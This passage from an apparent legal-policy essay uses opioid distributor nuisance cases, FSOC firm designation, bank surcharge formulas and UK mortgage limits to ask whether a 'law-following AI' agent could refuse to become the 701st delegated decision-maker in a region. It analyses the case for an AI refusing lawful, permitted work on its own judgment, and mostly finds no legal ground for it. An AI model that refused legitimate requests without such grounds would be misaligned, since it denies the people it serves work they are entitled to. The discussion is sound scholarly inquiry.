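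Knowledge would also matter. An agent that sees only one organisation's files can plead ignorance, like an organ player who cannot hear the other organ, but it loses that excuse if it learns of the 700 earlier delegations from its principal or a public report. A supplier that has sold agents to 400 of the organisations already knows much of the total, so a plaintiff might have a better case against the supplier than against any of its customers. A rule based on knowledge also gives organisations a reason to avoid finding out about other delegations, unless courts hold them responsible for what they should have known.

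The comparison fails because nuisance law protects different interests. Private nuisance protects the use of land, and losing a human loan officer does not interfere with anyone's use of their home. Public nuisance protects rights such as public health, safety and comfort, and the use of roads and rivers. No court has recognised a public right to have human beings decide applications, or to have enough people nearby who could correct an agent's decision. A resident who suffered a serious loss from a bad decision would usually have a dispute with one lender or office, and a resident who sued over the region's general loss of control might lack standing.

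Courts do sometimes extend public nuisance. *On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg, 2024) describes efforts to use it against product manufacturers, energy companies and internet platforms, and a debate among scholars about how far it may legitimately go. Smith's lawyers proposed a public right to a safe and habitable climate, partly because people need such a climate to exercise all their other rights. A plaintiff could similarly argue that rights to fair treatment are worth little if nobody is left who can correct a wrong decision. But the New Zealand judges did not need to adopt the climate right, because Smith also relied on familiar rights to health, safety and comfort. The 701st request does not clearly threaten any of these, so an agent that honestly predicted how a court would rule could not refuse it as a nuisance.

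## Opioid distribution: lawful shipments summed into a public nuisance

American states, cities and counties have filed thousands of lawsuits over prescription opioids, addictive painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone. Many of the lawsuits allege a public nuisance. Some of the defendants are distributors, which buy pills from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Most individual deliveries looked like ordinary business, and one question in these cases is whether a large number of deliveries to one place can together interfere unreasonably with public health.

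In one such case, Cabell County, West Virginia, and its largest city, Huntington, sued the country's three biggest distributors in 2017: AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson. The distributors won after a full trial in 2022, lost on appeal in October 2025, and won again before the original judge in November 2026.

### The pills and two theories of fault

The federal appeals court's opinion in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025) records that by 2017 more than 10 per cent of the area's nearly 150,000 people were or had been addicted to opioids. Between 2001 and 2017, the county's annual rate of fatal overdoses rose from 16.6 to 213.9 per 100,000 people. At times, up to a tenth of the babies born at the main hospital suffered drug withdrawal.

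Pill counts vary with what they include. The three companies shipped 51.3 million opioid pills to retail pharmacies in the community between 2006 and 2014, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The plaintiffs put the figure for the same years at more than 127 million, or about 142 pills per person per year, according to Bloomberg News' *Opioid Distributors Win Case Alleging They Fueled Drug Abuse*.

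According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that the distributors kept shipping quantities that they "knew or should have known" were more than any legitimate market could use. This allegation can support two theories. On the volume theory, the number of pills alone made the shipments unreasonable. On the monitoring theory, the distributors broke a federal duty to catch particular orders, which let the excess pills through.

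### The duty to watch for suspicious orders

The monitoring theory depends on the Controlled Substances Act, the statute that banned Diane Monson's cannabis plants. The Act allows doctors to prescribe opioids but confines the drugs to a closed chain of manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors, all of whom must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The main danger is "diversion", in which lawfully made drugs end up in illegal use. Keenan describes what a distributor has to do about it:

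1. Before it accepts a pharmacy as a customer, it checks whether the pharmacy follows the rules.
2. It runs a system to detect suspicious orders, meaning orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern.
3. It reports each suspicious order to the DEA.
4. It then refuses to ship the order, or investigates and ships only if it can establish that diversion is unlikely.

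The distributor's duty concerns the next order, but it can recognise a suspicious order only by comparing it with others. An order for 5,000 pills might be routine for a pharmacy that always buys that many and suspicious for one that bought 500 the month before. Filling an order that would be lawful on its own can therefore be unlawful because of what the distributor knows about the running total.

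Each distributor saw mainly its own sales, so its total could leave out pills that a pharmacy bought elsewhere. If three distributors each flag a pharmacy's orders above 10,000 pills a month, the pharmacy can buy nearly 30,000 without being flagged by dividing its orders among them. The DEA is responsible for the wider total, and its investigators combine reports from the whole supply chain.

Federal officials have enforced the duty several times. McKesson agreed to pay $150 million in January 2017 over claims that it had failed to report many suspicious orders, and Cardinal had agreed to pay $44 million on similar charges a month earlier (Fortune, 2017). In December 2022 the Justice Department sued AmerisourceBergen, accusing it of failing to report suspicious orders. The department alleged that the company knew two pharmacies it supplied were selling drugs for cash in car parks to people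 who were probably addicted (Medical Xpress, *US sues top drug firm over opioid distribution*, 2022).

Cencora replies that DEA officials tried to make private companies do the DEA's job of deciding which pharmacies may dispense opioids. The complaint has some merit, because the DEA could see more than any one distributor and could cancel a pharmacy's registration, while a distributor could only stop selling to it. But the DEA lacked the staff to examine every registered business closely, which is why the rules require distributors to check orders themselves.

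### How the limits rose

Each distributor set a monthly limit for each pharmacy and held any order that reached it, so that employees could decide whether the order was suspicious. The DEA did not prescribe a formula. AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times a pharmacy's average monthly purchases of a drug over the previous four months. Cardinal set it at four times the average for pharmacies of similar size.

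A limit based on a pharmacy's own recent purchases rises with them. Suppose a pharmacy has been buying 1,000 pills a month and begins increasing its order by half each month, while its distributor recalculates the limit monthly by AmerisourceBergen's formula. The pharmacy orders 1,500 pills against a limit of 3,000, then 2,250 against 3,375, then 3,375 against about 4,300. After a year it is buying about 130,000 pills a month without ever having reached the limit. No real pharmacy grew like this, but the example shows that a formula designed to catch sudden jumps can miss gradual growth.

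The distributors also raised limits by hand. One AmerisourceBergen employee emailed pharmacies to warn them that they were close to their limits and could ask for an increase, to avoid "a bunch of orders" going to the DEA. McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic". Between 2007 and 2011 AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders over the limit from a single Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them, about 2 per cent. Keenan accepted that raising a limit did not explicitly break any DEA regulation, but it let the distributors ship more pills and report fewer orders.

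### The trial and the 2022 judgment

Judge David Faber heard *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al.* without a jury between May and July 2021. Seventy witnesses testified (Faber, 2022). Neither side disputed that there was an opioid epidemic or that prescription opioids had helped fuel it.

Faber ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He held that West Virginia's public nuisance law did not cover the sale of products, because the state's highest court had applied it only to interference with public property or resources. If the law covered products, he reasoned, governments could sue over any product with a known risk, however useful.

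The judge also held that the plaintiffs would have lost even if nuisance law applied. He read the Act as requiring distributors only to avoid supplying pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market, and found that they had done so. He also found that they had not caused the oversupply, since medical opinion had favoured treating pain more aggressively since the 1990s and doctors had decided how many opioids to prescribe. ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial* quotes him as saying that 99% of those doctors "were acting in good faith". He rejected the plaintiffs' plan for the distributors to pay $2.5 billion towards prevention and treatment over 15 years, because he thought a court could order them only to stop the harmful conduct.

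Faber's reasoning on causation concerns a supply chain, in which a pill reaches a patient only if a distributor delivers it, a doctor prescribes it and a pharmacist dispenses it. Any of them can stop that pill, unless the pharmacy finds another distributor. The Baltimore slaughterhouses polluted side by side, so one butcher could stop and leave the stream almost as foul. A refusal in the opioid chain can therefore make more difference than Schaefer's could, but each business can also blame someone else in the chain. CVS Health (2021), which owns a large pharmacy chain, did this after losing a trial in Cleveland, saying that doctors write prescriptions and pharmacists fill them. The doctors, in turn, were mostly treating one patient at a time. If courts accept this defence from everyone in the chain, nobody is held responsible for the combined harm.

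### The appeal

The appeal went to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia and nearby states, which asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled substance could create a public nuisance under state law. In May 2025 the state court declined to answer because the parties still disagreed about the facts, WV MetroNews (2025) reported. Two of the state court's five judges would have answered yes.

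The Fourth Circuit therefore had to predict what the state court would have decided, the method O'Keefe and colleagues favour for a law-following AI. Faber had already made a prediction, and the Fourth Circuit made the opposite one on 28 October 2025. By then, federal trial judges within West Virginia also disagreed about the question, according to Law360's *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al*. An AI agent that honestly tried to predict the law in Huntington that summer could not have been confident of its answer.

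Keenan, writing for all three judges, noted that West Virginia defines public nuisance broadly and has never excluded products from it. The conduct does not have to be unlawful, although unlawful conduct is one way to show that an interference was unreasonable. If the defendant complied with the law, a judge weighs the conduct's usefulness against its harm.

Faber had assumed in that weighing that the distributors had complied with the Act. Keenan held that he had misread the Act. The duty applies to every order, and its purpose is to catch trouble long before a pharmacy becomes part of the illegal market. She wrote that the Act emphasises spotting oversupply before its "cumulative effects place an effective solution beyond reach". This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' worry about gradual disempowerment, although here Congress and the DEA had already made distributors responsible for watching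 for oversupply.

The misreading also undermined Faber's findings on causation. He had not properly considered the raised limits, or what the distributors could have learned about a few extreme prescribers. In a given year, the top 1 per cent of prescribers in the county accounted for more than 40 per cent of the opioid pills. Two doctors together prescribed more than 24 million pills over about two decades, and both eventually lost their licences. An expert testified, without contradiction, that the distributors had access to data that would have identified such doctors. Under West Virginia law, a later act by someone else does not excuse an earlier wrongdoer who could reasonably have foreseen it.

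The Fourth Circuit also held that a judge may order defendants to pay for repairing the harm. It sent the case back for Faber to decide again under the correct standard, and did not itself find the distributors liable.

### The November 2026 ruling

The parties disagreed about how much was left to decide. The distributors argued in January 2026 that the appeal had left all of Faber's findings of fact intact (Mealey's, *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied at a May hearing that those findings rested on the wrong standard and that distributors had a duty to block suspicious orders.

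In November, Faber again ruled for the distributors, in a 243-page ruling. He said the plaintiffs were essentially arguing that "the volume of opioids distributed was in and of itself unreasonable" (Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). He asked how it could be unreasonable for a wholesaler to fill bulk orders from pharmacies that needed the drugs for prescriptions doctors had written in good faith. He also pointed out that distributors did not see individual prescriptions. He attributed the volume to overprescribing rather than illegal prescribing, and found no "competent evidence" that illegal prescribing had brought in the drugs.

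On this reasoning, if it is reasonable to fill one order for legitimate prescriptions, it is reasonable to fill a million. In the river cases, by contrast, an act that is reasonable alone can become unreasonable when the person doing it knows what others are adding. But unlike blood dumped in a stream, a delivery of painkillers can do good, since some may go to a cancer patient. A distributor that cut its deliveries just because the county's total looked high, without knowing which prescriptions were excessive, would have left some people in pain. Faber's question is therefore a strong reply to the volume theory.

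Doctors' general good faith is a weaker reply to the monitoring theory. Whether an order is suspicious depends on its size, frequency and pattern, and a distributor has to report a suspicious order even if every prescription behind it later proves lawful. Good faith among doctors also does not explain why a company that flagged 775 orders from one pharmacy reported only 16.

The distributors have a better defence on causation. AmerisourceBergen did not report the other 759 orders, but if a proper investigation would have cleared nearly all of them, the same pills would have reached the same patients. The plaintiffs need to show that a substantial number of pills would have stayed out of the county if the distributors had followed the rules. It helps the plaintiffs that prescribing was concentrated among a few doctors, because a distributor that investigated the pharmacies filling those doctors'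 prescriptions might have stopped a large share of the supply.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Farrell, told Jenkins that they would appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, but they can if the judge applied the wrong legal standard in reaching those findings. The appeal is therefore likely to depend on whether Faber, in his new findings, applied the duty to check each order as Keenan explained it.

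### Other courts

Courts elsewhere also disagree, and several of their rulings depend on local statutes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state's nuisance law does not extend to making, marketing and selling prescription opioids. In a passage Keenan quotes, the court objected to liability based on the acts "not of one manufacturer, but an industry". It rejected aggregation more directly than anything in Faber's reasoning, though it was interpreting its own state's nuisance statutes. In December 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that a state statute had abolished common-law nuisance claims of this kind over the sale of products, so its ruling offers little guidance on whether a court should add up shipments where no such statute exists.

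In San Francisco, by contrast, a federal judge in 2022 allowed a claim that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had substantially contributed to the city's opioid epidemic. A Baltimore jury also found against McKesson and AmerisourceBergen, but its award of damages assumed that the two companies were responsible for 97 per cent of the harm from the city's epidemic between 2011 and 2029. In *MCC Baltimore v. Purdue Pharma L.P* (2025), the Baltimore City Circuit Court judge held that the evidence could support a share of just under 20 per cent at most. He cut the damages by about four-fifths, to $37.4 million for McKesson and $14.4 million for AmerisourceBergen.

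The Baltimore case shows that a company can be liable for contributing to a nuisance without owing its full cost, much as Lliuya asked RWE for only a fraction of the cost of flood protection. But that fraction was based on emissions records, and nobody has an equally good way to divide responsibility for an overdose among the doctor, the pharmacy, the distributor, the manufacturer and whoever sold the drug illegally.

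Pennsylvania may be the next state to settle the question. In *Pa. SC will decide fate of Philadelphia's 'public nuisance' opioid lawsuit*, O'Brien (2026) reported in October that the state's Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether Philadelphia can sue CVS and other pharmacies.

### What the settlements show

The distributors have paid far more in settlements than any court has ordered them to pay in these cases. They agreed to pay up to $21 billion to resolve thousands of claims by state and local governments, according to Carrier Management (2025). Communities in West Virginia stayed out of that agreement in the hope of recovering more. A lawyer for Cabell County told Douglas, a reporter for West Virginia's public broadcaster, that the distributors settled with the rest of the state's cities and counties for $400 million the day after Faber's 2022 ruling. Huntington and Cabell County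 received none of that money.

These settlement sums are poor evidence that the law treats many lawful shipments as a nuisance. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of losing a $2.5 billion claim has an expected loss of $250 million. It has reason to settle for up to that amount, plus what it would save in legal fees, even if it is fairly sure that the claim is wrong in law. In West Virginia, for example, the companies settled for $400 million just after a federal judge had accepted their main arguments. Settlements also leave no ruling for later judges to follow.

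The national settlement, the *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022), changed how the distributors work. Most of its rules on their conduct last for ten years. It also provided for a clearinghouse to pool the three companies' data, so that each could take account of what a pharmacy was buying from the others. This addresses the problem of pharmacies splitting their orders among distributors, and the companies accepted it by contract.

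### The 701st request and the missing duty to monitor

A company that supplies AI agents to the region is in a similar position to a drug distributor, because it fills orders from customers who decide, lawfully and in good faith, to hand over their decisions. Faber's question then becomes how supplying, or being, the 701st agent could be unreasonable when each organisation had a sensible reason for wanting one. Without a duty to monitor delegations, his reasoning protects the organisation, the supplier and the agent, even if all of them know about the other 700.

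Keenan's opinion would not help the agent refuse either. She faulted Faber mainly for misreading a duty that the Controlled Substances Act already created, and no statute creates a similar duty for delegation. West Virginia judges can also weigh the harms of lawful conduct, but only where the conduct interferes with a public right. Opioids plainly threatened public health, but no court has recognised a public right to human decisions.

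A legislature could impose a similar duty on suppliers of AI agents. A supplier might have to hold any order from an organisation that planned to dismiss its last human reviewers, report it to a public authority, and fill it only after checking that someone could still correct the agent's mistakes. A law-following AI would then have a legal ground to decline the 701st request until the supplier had checked. The legislature would also need to set the limits itself, because a supplier paid for each delegation would have the same reason to raise them as the distributors had.

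A similar duty for AI suppliers could not simply copy the definition of a suspicious order. That definition covers orders that depart from a normal pattern, and once 700 organisations have delegated their decisions to AI, another delegation is normal. A supplier that applied the test would have flagged the first few organisations, when the region still had plenty of experienced staff, but would not flag the 701st.

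## Naming firms whose failure would endanger the financial system

Every drug distributor registered with the DEA has to watch for suspicious orders, however small its business. Financial law also imposes some duties only on firms that regulators have named because of the damage their failure would do to everyone else. Regulators can name a firm even if it is profitable and has broken no rule.

### How a sound firm can endanger others

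Suppose a firm has a 1 in 200 chance of failing in any year. Its owners would lose $50 billion, and the rest of the economy would lose $400 billion. The owners' expected loss is $250 million a year, while everyone else's is $2 billion. The owners may sensibly decide that the firm is safe enough, because they count only their own losses.

Much of that harm spreads through a firm's debts and contracts. Before 2008, the insurer American International Group (AIG) had promised to compensate large banks if mortgage investments went bad. When AIG ran out of cash in September 2008, the US government lent it $85 billion, largely because its failure would have passed the losses on to those banks.

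Runs can spread losses between firms that have no dealings with each other. The Reserve Primary Fund, which many investors treated like a bank account, had a little over 1 per cent of its money in Lehman Brothers debt. When Lehman failed, the fund's investors rushed to withdraw, and investors in other funds soon did the same because they could not tell which were safe.

In a fire sale, one firm's losses spread to others through falling prices. Suppose an investment firm owns $100 billion of bonds, bought with $5 billion of its own money and $95 billion of loans, and its lenders will not let its assets exceed 20 times its own money. If bond prices fall by 2 per cent, the firm has $98 billion of bonds and $3 billion of its own money, which supports only $60 billion of bonds, so it has to sell $38 billion. In general, a firm whose assets are at its lenders' limit of *L* times its own money has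 to sell a fraction *x*(*L* − 1) of their original value after a price fall of *x*. Selling is prudent for the firm, but it pushes prices down further, and other firms with the same bonds then have to sell too.

A firm's failure can also deprive others of a service that nobody else can quickly supply, such as processing payments.

### Designation under section 113

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Section 113 lets the Council designate a "nonbank financial company", such as an insurer or an asset manager, for supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The largest banks do not need designation because the Federal Reserve already supervises them.

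The statute, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, sets out most of the procedure:

1. The company must be mainly financial. Under the U.S. Code, at least 85 per cent of its revenue or its assets must come from or relate to financial activities.
2. The Council asks whether the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability, or whether its activities could do so because of their size, mix or connections with other firms.
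3. It has to consider ten listed factors and any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. The list includes the company's borrowing, its dealings with other large firms, its reliance on short-term funding, its importance as a lender and how closely other agencies already regulate it.
4. It gives the company written notice and a chance to contest the proposal at a hearing.
5. Two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes, and the Secretary has a veto.

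The company then has 30 days to sue. A court can overturn the decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning the Council did not reason properly. The Council must review each designation at least once a year.

A designated company must meet stricter standards than its competitors. The Federal Reserve sets requirements for its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and for the cash it can raise quickly. The company also undergoes stress tests and writes a plan for its own orderly bankruptcy. It can keep selling the same products to the same customers. The Federal Reserve can order it to drop an activity or sell assets only if the company poses a "grave threat" to financial stability and two-thirds of the Council agrees.

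Section 113 adds up a single company's activities and the losses its failure would cause to others, whereas the cases on wheat, nitrogen and river pollution added up similar acts by different people.

### MetLife

The Council has designated four companies under section 113: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and the life insurer MetLife in December 2014. According to Business Insurance (2016), MetLife was the only insurer to challenge its designation in court. The Council had argued that financial distress at MetLife could hurt the firms that dealt with the company and force it to sell assets fast enough to disrupt markets.

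Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation on 30 March 2016. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016) explains that she accepted that MetLife did enough financial business to be eligible. But she objected to how the Council had reached its decision. It had said in guidance from 2012 that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but for MetLife it assumed distress and considered the consequences. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports this as a central error. The judge also found that the Council had predicted serious damage to the economy "but never explained how it would result", according to Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*.

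Her other main objection was that the Council had ignored what designation would cost MetLife. The statute does not list cost as a factor, so Collyer relied on the word "appropriate" in its catch-all clause. The Supreme Court had held in 2015 that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must consider cost. This part of the ruling is weaker because the clause covers only "risk-related" factors, and the cost of compliance is not obviously one of them.

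The point about vulnerability was sound but narrow. The test under Section 113 is whether a company's distress "could" threaten the system, which can easily mean that the Council may assume the distress. MetLife won because the Council had promised to do more than assume distress, then broke that promise without admitting it. The Council would have been in a much better position if it had withdrawn the promise openly.

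Jacob Lew, the Treasury Secretary at the time, complained that the ruling left a huge and highly connected company with less oversight than before the financial crisis. The government appealed the ruling but withdrew the appeal in 2018, under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. By then the Council had released AIG and GE Capital, which had sold most of its business. It released Prudential that October. It has designated no company since MetLife, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, so the list has been empty since 2018.

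### Guidance in 2019, 2023 and 2026

In 2019, the Council published guidance that made three commitments about how it would use section 113. It would first try to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurred, and designate a company only if that failed. It would estimate how likely the company was to get into distress. It would also designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes. In 2023, under the Biden administration, the Council dropped all three commitments.

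The Council now plans to bring them back. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission and has a vote on the Council, said in December 2025 that designation had been "misguided from the start" and could become a weapon against companies that an activist Council disliked (SEC, 2025). In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose new guidance, which also raises the threshold (Federal Register, 2026). The 2023 approach defined a threat to stability as events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. Under the proposal, the damage to the wider economy would have to be "severe". A company under review would usually get a chance to fix the problem first, generally within 180 days.

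Insurers and asset managers welcomed the plan, which would make designation "all but impossible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen and two allies opposed it in their *Comment to FSOC*, arguing that it would make dangerous firms harder to designate. The Council was still working on the final text in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists no vote on it at the September meeting. Congress may also restrict the Council. In February the House passed a bill that would require the Council to consider alternatives with the company and its regulator before voting on a designation, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Rep. Foster's Bipartisan FSOC Improvement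 Act Passes House* (2026).

The change may matter less than either side suggests, because the easier rules of 2023 also produced no designations. Government inspectors found that the Council's designations committee, which was supposed to meet every quarter, did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. According to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the Council explained that it had selected no company for the committee to consider.

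The case for estimating likelihood is nevertheless good in principle. For the firm whose failure would cost other people $400 billion, supervision that cut the yearly chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent would have an expected benefit of $800 million a year. Cutting the chance from 0.05 to 0.03 per cent would bring only $80 million. A designation that cost $300 million a year would be worthwhile only in the first case. But nobody can reliably tell a 0.5 per cent chance from a 0.05 per cent chance for a company that has never failed. The proposal acknowledges that rare disasters are hard to quantify, and would not require the Council to find distress reasonably likely. Much will depend on how much uncertainty the Council is willing to accept in these estimates.

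### Scoring the largest banks

Regulators use a formula instead of a vote to decide which of the world's biggest banks to list. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, designed the formula, and the Financial Stability Board, a related international body, publishes the list each year.

The formula has five categories, each worth a fifth of the score: size, connections with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, complexity, and business across borders. Most categories average several measures. For each measure, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000. If the banks in the sample have €100 trillion of loans and other exposures in total and one bank has €3.9 trillion of them, that bank scores 390 for size.

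The figures below are for an invented bank.

| Category | Share of the sample total | Points counted |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.9% | 390 |
| Connections | 3.6% | 360 |
| Hard-to-replace services | 11.5% | 500 (the maximum for this category) |
| Complexity | 5.8% | 580 |
| Cross-border business | 4.2% | 420 |
| **Average** | | **450** |

Supervisors require a bank that scores at least 130 to hold capital above the ordinary minimum, set as a percentage of its assets weighted for risk. The surcharge is 1 per cent for scores from 130 to 229, then 1.5, 2 and 2.5 per cent for the next three 100-point brackets, and 3.5 per cent from 530 to 629. The invented bank's surcharge is 2.5 per cent, or €40 billion if its risk-weighted assets are €1.6 trillion. Without the 500-point maximum for services, it would have scored 580 and needed €56 billion. On the November 2025 list, JPMorgan Chase was the only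 bank in the 2.5 per cent bracket, and no bank was in a higher one.

The surcharge is meant to make a bank less likely to fail the more harm its failure would cause. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, it should be about a fifth as likely to fail. The surcharge follows this rule only roughly because it is set in brackets, and a bank just above a boundary can save billions by shrinking slightly. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year, after finding signs that banks were reducing their figures before the reporting date.

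The formula also shares a flaw with New Jersey's medians. It measures each bank's share of a total, so if every bank in the sample doubled its lending and complexity, no score would change, even though the whole system might be far more dangerous.

### Regulating a firm or an activity

One argument for regulating activities instead of named firms is that designation misses firms that are dangerous only as a group. Suppose 500 investment funds each hold $2 billion of the same bonds, bought mostly with borrowed money. No fund is big enough to be a threat alone, so the Council could study every fund and never find one to designate. But if prices fall and all the funds have to sell at once, up to $1 trillion of bonds could come onto the market. A limit on borrowing for all such funds would address the problem directly, much as limits on individual mortgages apply to small lenders as well as large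 ones.

Activity rules are also fairer to competitors. If the Council designates one of two similar insurers, that insurer has higher costs and may lose customers to the other for reasons unrelated to price or quality. The risky business may move to the insurer with fewer rules.

On the other hand, a company can be dangerous because of how its activities combine. AIG's losses in 2008 came partly from promises it had made to banks and partly from a separate business that lent out its insurers' securities. AIG had to find cash for both at the same time. A regulator watching only one of these activities could have missed the danger to the whole company. The activity approach also depends on an agency that has the power to make the rule and is willing to use it. The Council can recommend stricter rules to other agencies, but they do not have to adopt them. In its own proposal, the Council acknowledges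 that starting with activities may delay action on a threat that designation would address better.

Neither approach can replace the other. Starting with activities makes sense when many firms engage in the same risky activity and a regulator already has authority over them. It is much riskier when the danger comes from one unusual company that no agency fully supervises, the situation Congress wrote section 113 for. The 2026 proposal keeps designation available for such a company, but the extra steps could take more time than regulators have in a crisis.

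### A large AI supplier and its customers

The Council could not designate a general supplier of AI agents under section 113, because such a company earns most of its money from software and would fall far short of the 85 per cent test. A legislature could write a similar law for AI suppliers, and EU law already imposes extra duties on very large online platforms and on providers of the most capable AI models.

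Suppose such a law existed and the regulator named the company that had sold agents to 400 of the 700 organisations. The supplier might have to hold more capital, test how its systems behave under strain and plan for another company to take over its customers if it failed. The regulator might also require it to keep trained people in reserve to decide applications during an outage. That would preserve some human skill in the region, and the supplier would probably raise its prices to cover the cost.

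The 701st organisation could still lawfully buy an agent. Its delegation would be far too small to attract attention, and its supplier's presence on a list would not change its duties. A law-following AI would have to check that the supplier was meeting its standards, and could refuse the work only if those standards restricted new customers. If the region's organisations had instead bought their agents from 70 small suppliers with ten customers each, the regulator might have no company to name, even though AI had replaced just as many human decision-makers.

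In designating firms, the Council is also mainly concerned with failure, such as a company running out of money or a critical service stopping. But people in the region could lose their ability to overrule agents while every supplier stayed profitable and every agent worked as intended. A supplier with ample capital and an excellent recovery plan might even speed up this loss, because organisations would have less reason to keep human staff as backup for the agents.

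## Mortgage limits: a risk to the whole system turned into a rule for one loan

Designation deals with a firm whose own failure would hurt others. A housing crash can do similar damage even if no single lender is dangerous, because it can grow out of hundreds of thousands of ordinary mortgages. Many countries therefore have macroprudential mortgage rules, which are meant to protect the whole financial system rather than a single bank or borrower. In Britain, one such rule could force a lender to turn away a couple it would have accepted a few months earlier, because the lender had already made too many loans like theirs.

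### How sensible loans can lead to a crash

Lenders judge a mortgage partly by two ratios. Loan-to-value compares the loan with the price of the home, and loan-to-income compares it with the borrower's yearly income. Suppose a couple earning £50,000 buys a £200,000 flat with a loan of £180,000. The loan is 90 per cent of the flat's value and 3.6 times the couple's income. If prices then rise by a quarter, another couple with the same income needs a £225,000 loan to buy an identical flat with a 10 per cent deposit. Loan-to-value is still 90 per cent, so by that measure the second loan looks as safe as the first, but it is 4.5 times the couple's income. Larger loans also let buyers bid more, which pushes prices up again.

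Heavy debt leaves households exposed when interest rates rise. If rates rise by *r* percentage points, a household's extra interest, as a percentage of its income, is *r* times its loan-to-income ratio. A rise of three points takes 10.8 per cent of the first couple's income and 13.5 per cent of the second's. Most people keep paying the mortgage and spend less on other things, which is prudent. But if a million households each spend £5,000 less in a year, businesses lose £5 billion in sales and some lay off staff, who then struggle to pay their own mortgages.

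British regulators worried mainly about this fall in spending. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, proposed guidance on mortgages in 2014. In it, the FCA said that rapid credit growth, which can accompany a rise in the number of highly indebted households, is strongly associated with later economic instability. This association does not prove that debt causes instability, since optimism about the economy could produce both. But the argument about spending gives a plausible reason to think debt at least makes a downturn worse.

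### From the national total to one application

The Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, looks for risks to the whole financial system. In June 2014 it was concerned about a marked rise in the share of mortgages that were large relative to income, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2014). Its decision reached lenders and borrowers through several other bodies, because the committee does not deal with borrowers or write the rules that lenders follow.

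| Step | Who takes it | What it involved under the 2014 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the total | Financial Policy Committee | Tracking household debt and the share of large loans |
| Choose a limit | Financial Policy Committee | At most 15% of new mortgages at 4.5 times income or more |
| Apply it to lenders | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and FCA | A PRA rule for banks and building societies, FCA guidance for other lenders |
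| Plan the year's lending | The lender's managers | An internal target, usually below 15% |
| Decide one application | A loan officer or a computer system | An offer, a smaller offer or a refusal |

The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and building societies, set out its version of the limit as a binding rule in *Implementing the Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2014). The version for lenders regulated only by the FCA was weaker. The FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2025) describes itself as general guidance, so a lender that exceeded 15 per cent was departing from its regulator's expectations but had not necessarily broken a rule. An AI agent that refuses only unlawful acts would have had stronger grounds to refuse at a bank than at one of these smaller lenders.

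The limit applies only to new loans. It excludes some kinds of borrowing, including mortgages on homes let to tenants. Small lenders are exempt. In July 2025 the PRA and FCA raised the threshold for this exemption from £100 million of lending a year to £150 million (*Amendments to PRA Rulebook and FCA Guidance on the de minimis threshold*, 2025).

### Loan 1,501

Suppose a bank made 10,000 mortgages in a year under the 2014 rule. Up to 15 per cent of them, or 1,500, could be large loans. The first couple to borrow £225,000 on an income of £50,000 counted towards that limit. Late in the year, another couple with the same income and deposit applied for the same loan to buy the flat next door. If the bank had already made 1,500 large loans, lending to the second couple would have put it over the limit. The loan officer could have known this only from the bank's running count, not from the couple's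 file.

The bank could have offered them £224,000, just under 4.5 times their income, which would not have counted towards the limit. It could also have made room for a larger loan by making more ordinary ones. A bank with *N* new mortgages may make at most 0.15*N* large ones, so 1,501 large loans are allowed once the total reaches 10,007. From 2017 the PRA measured the share over the latest four quarters, which gave lenders some time to correct an excess. It also required them to forecast how many of their offers would become completed loans. Most lenders stayed some way below 15 per cent to be safe.

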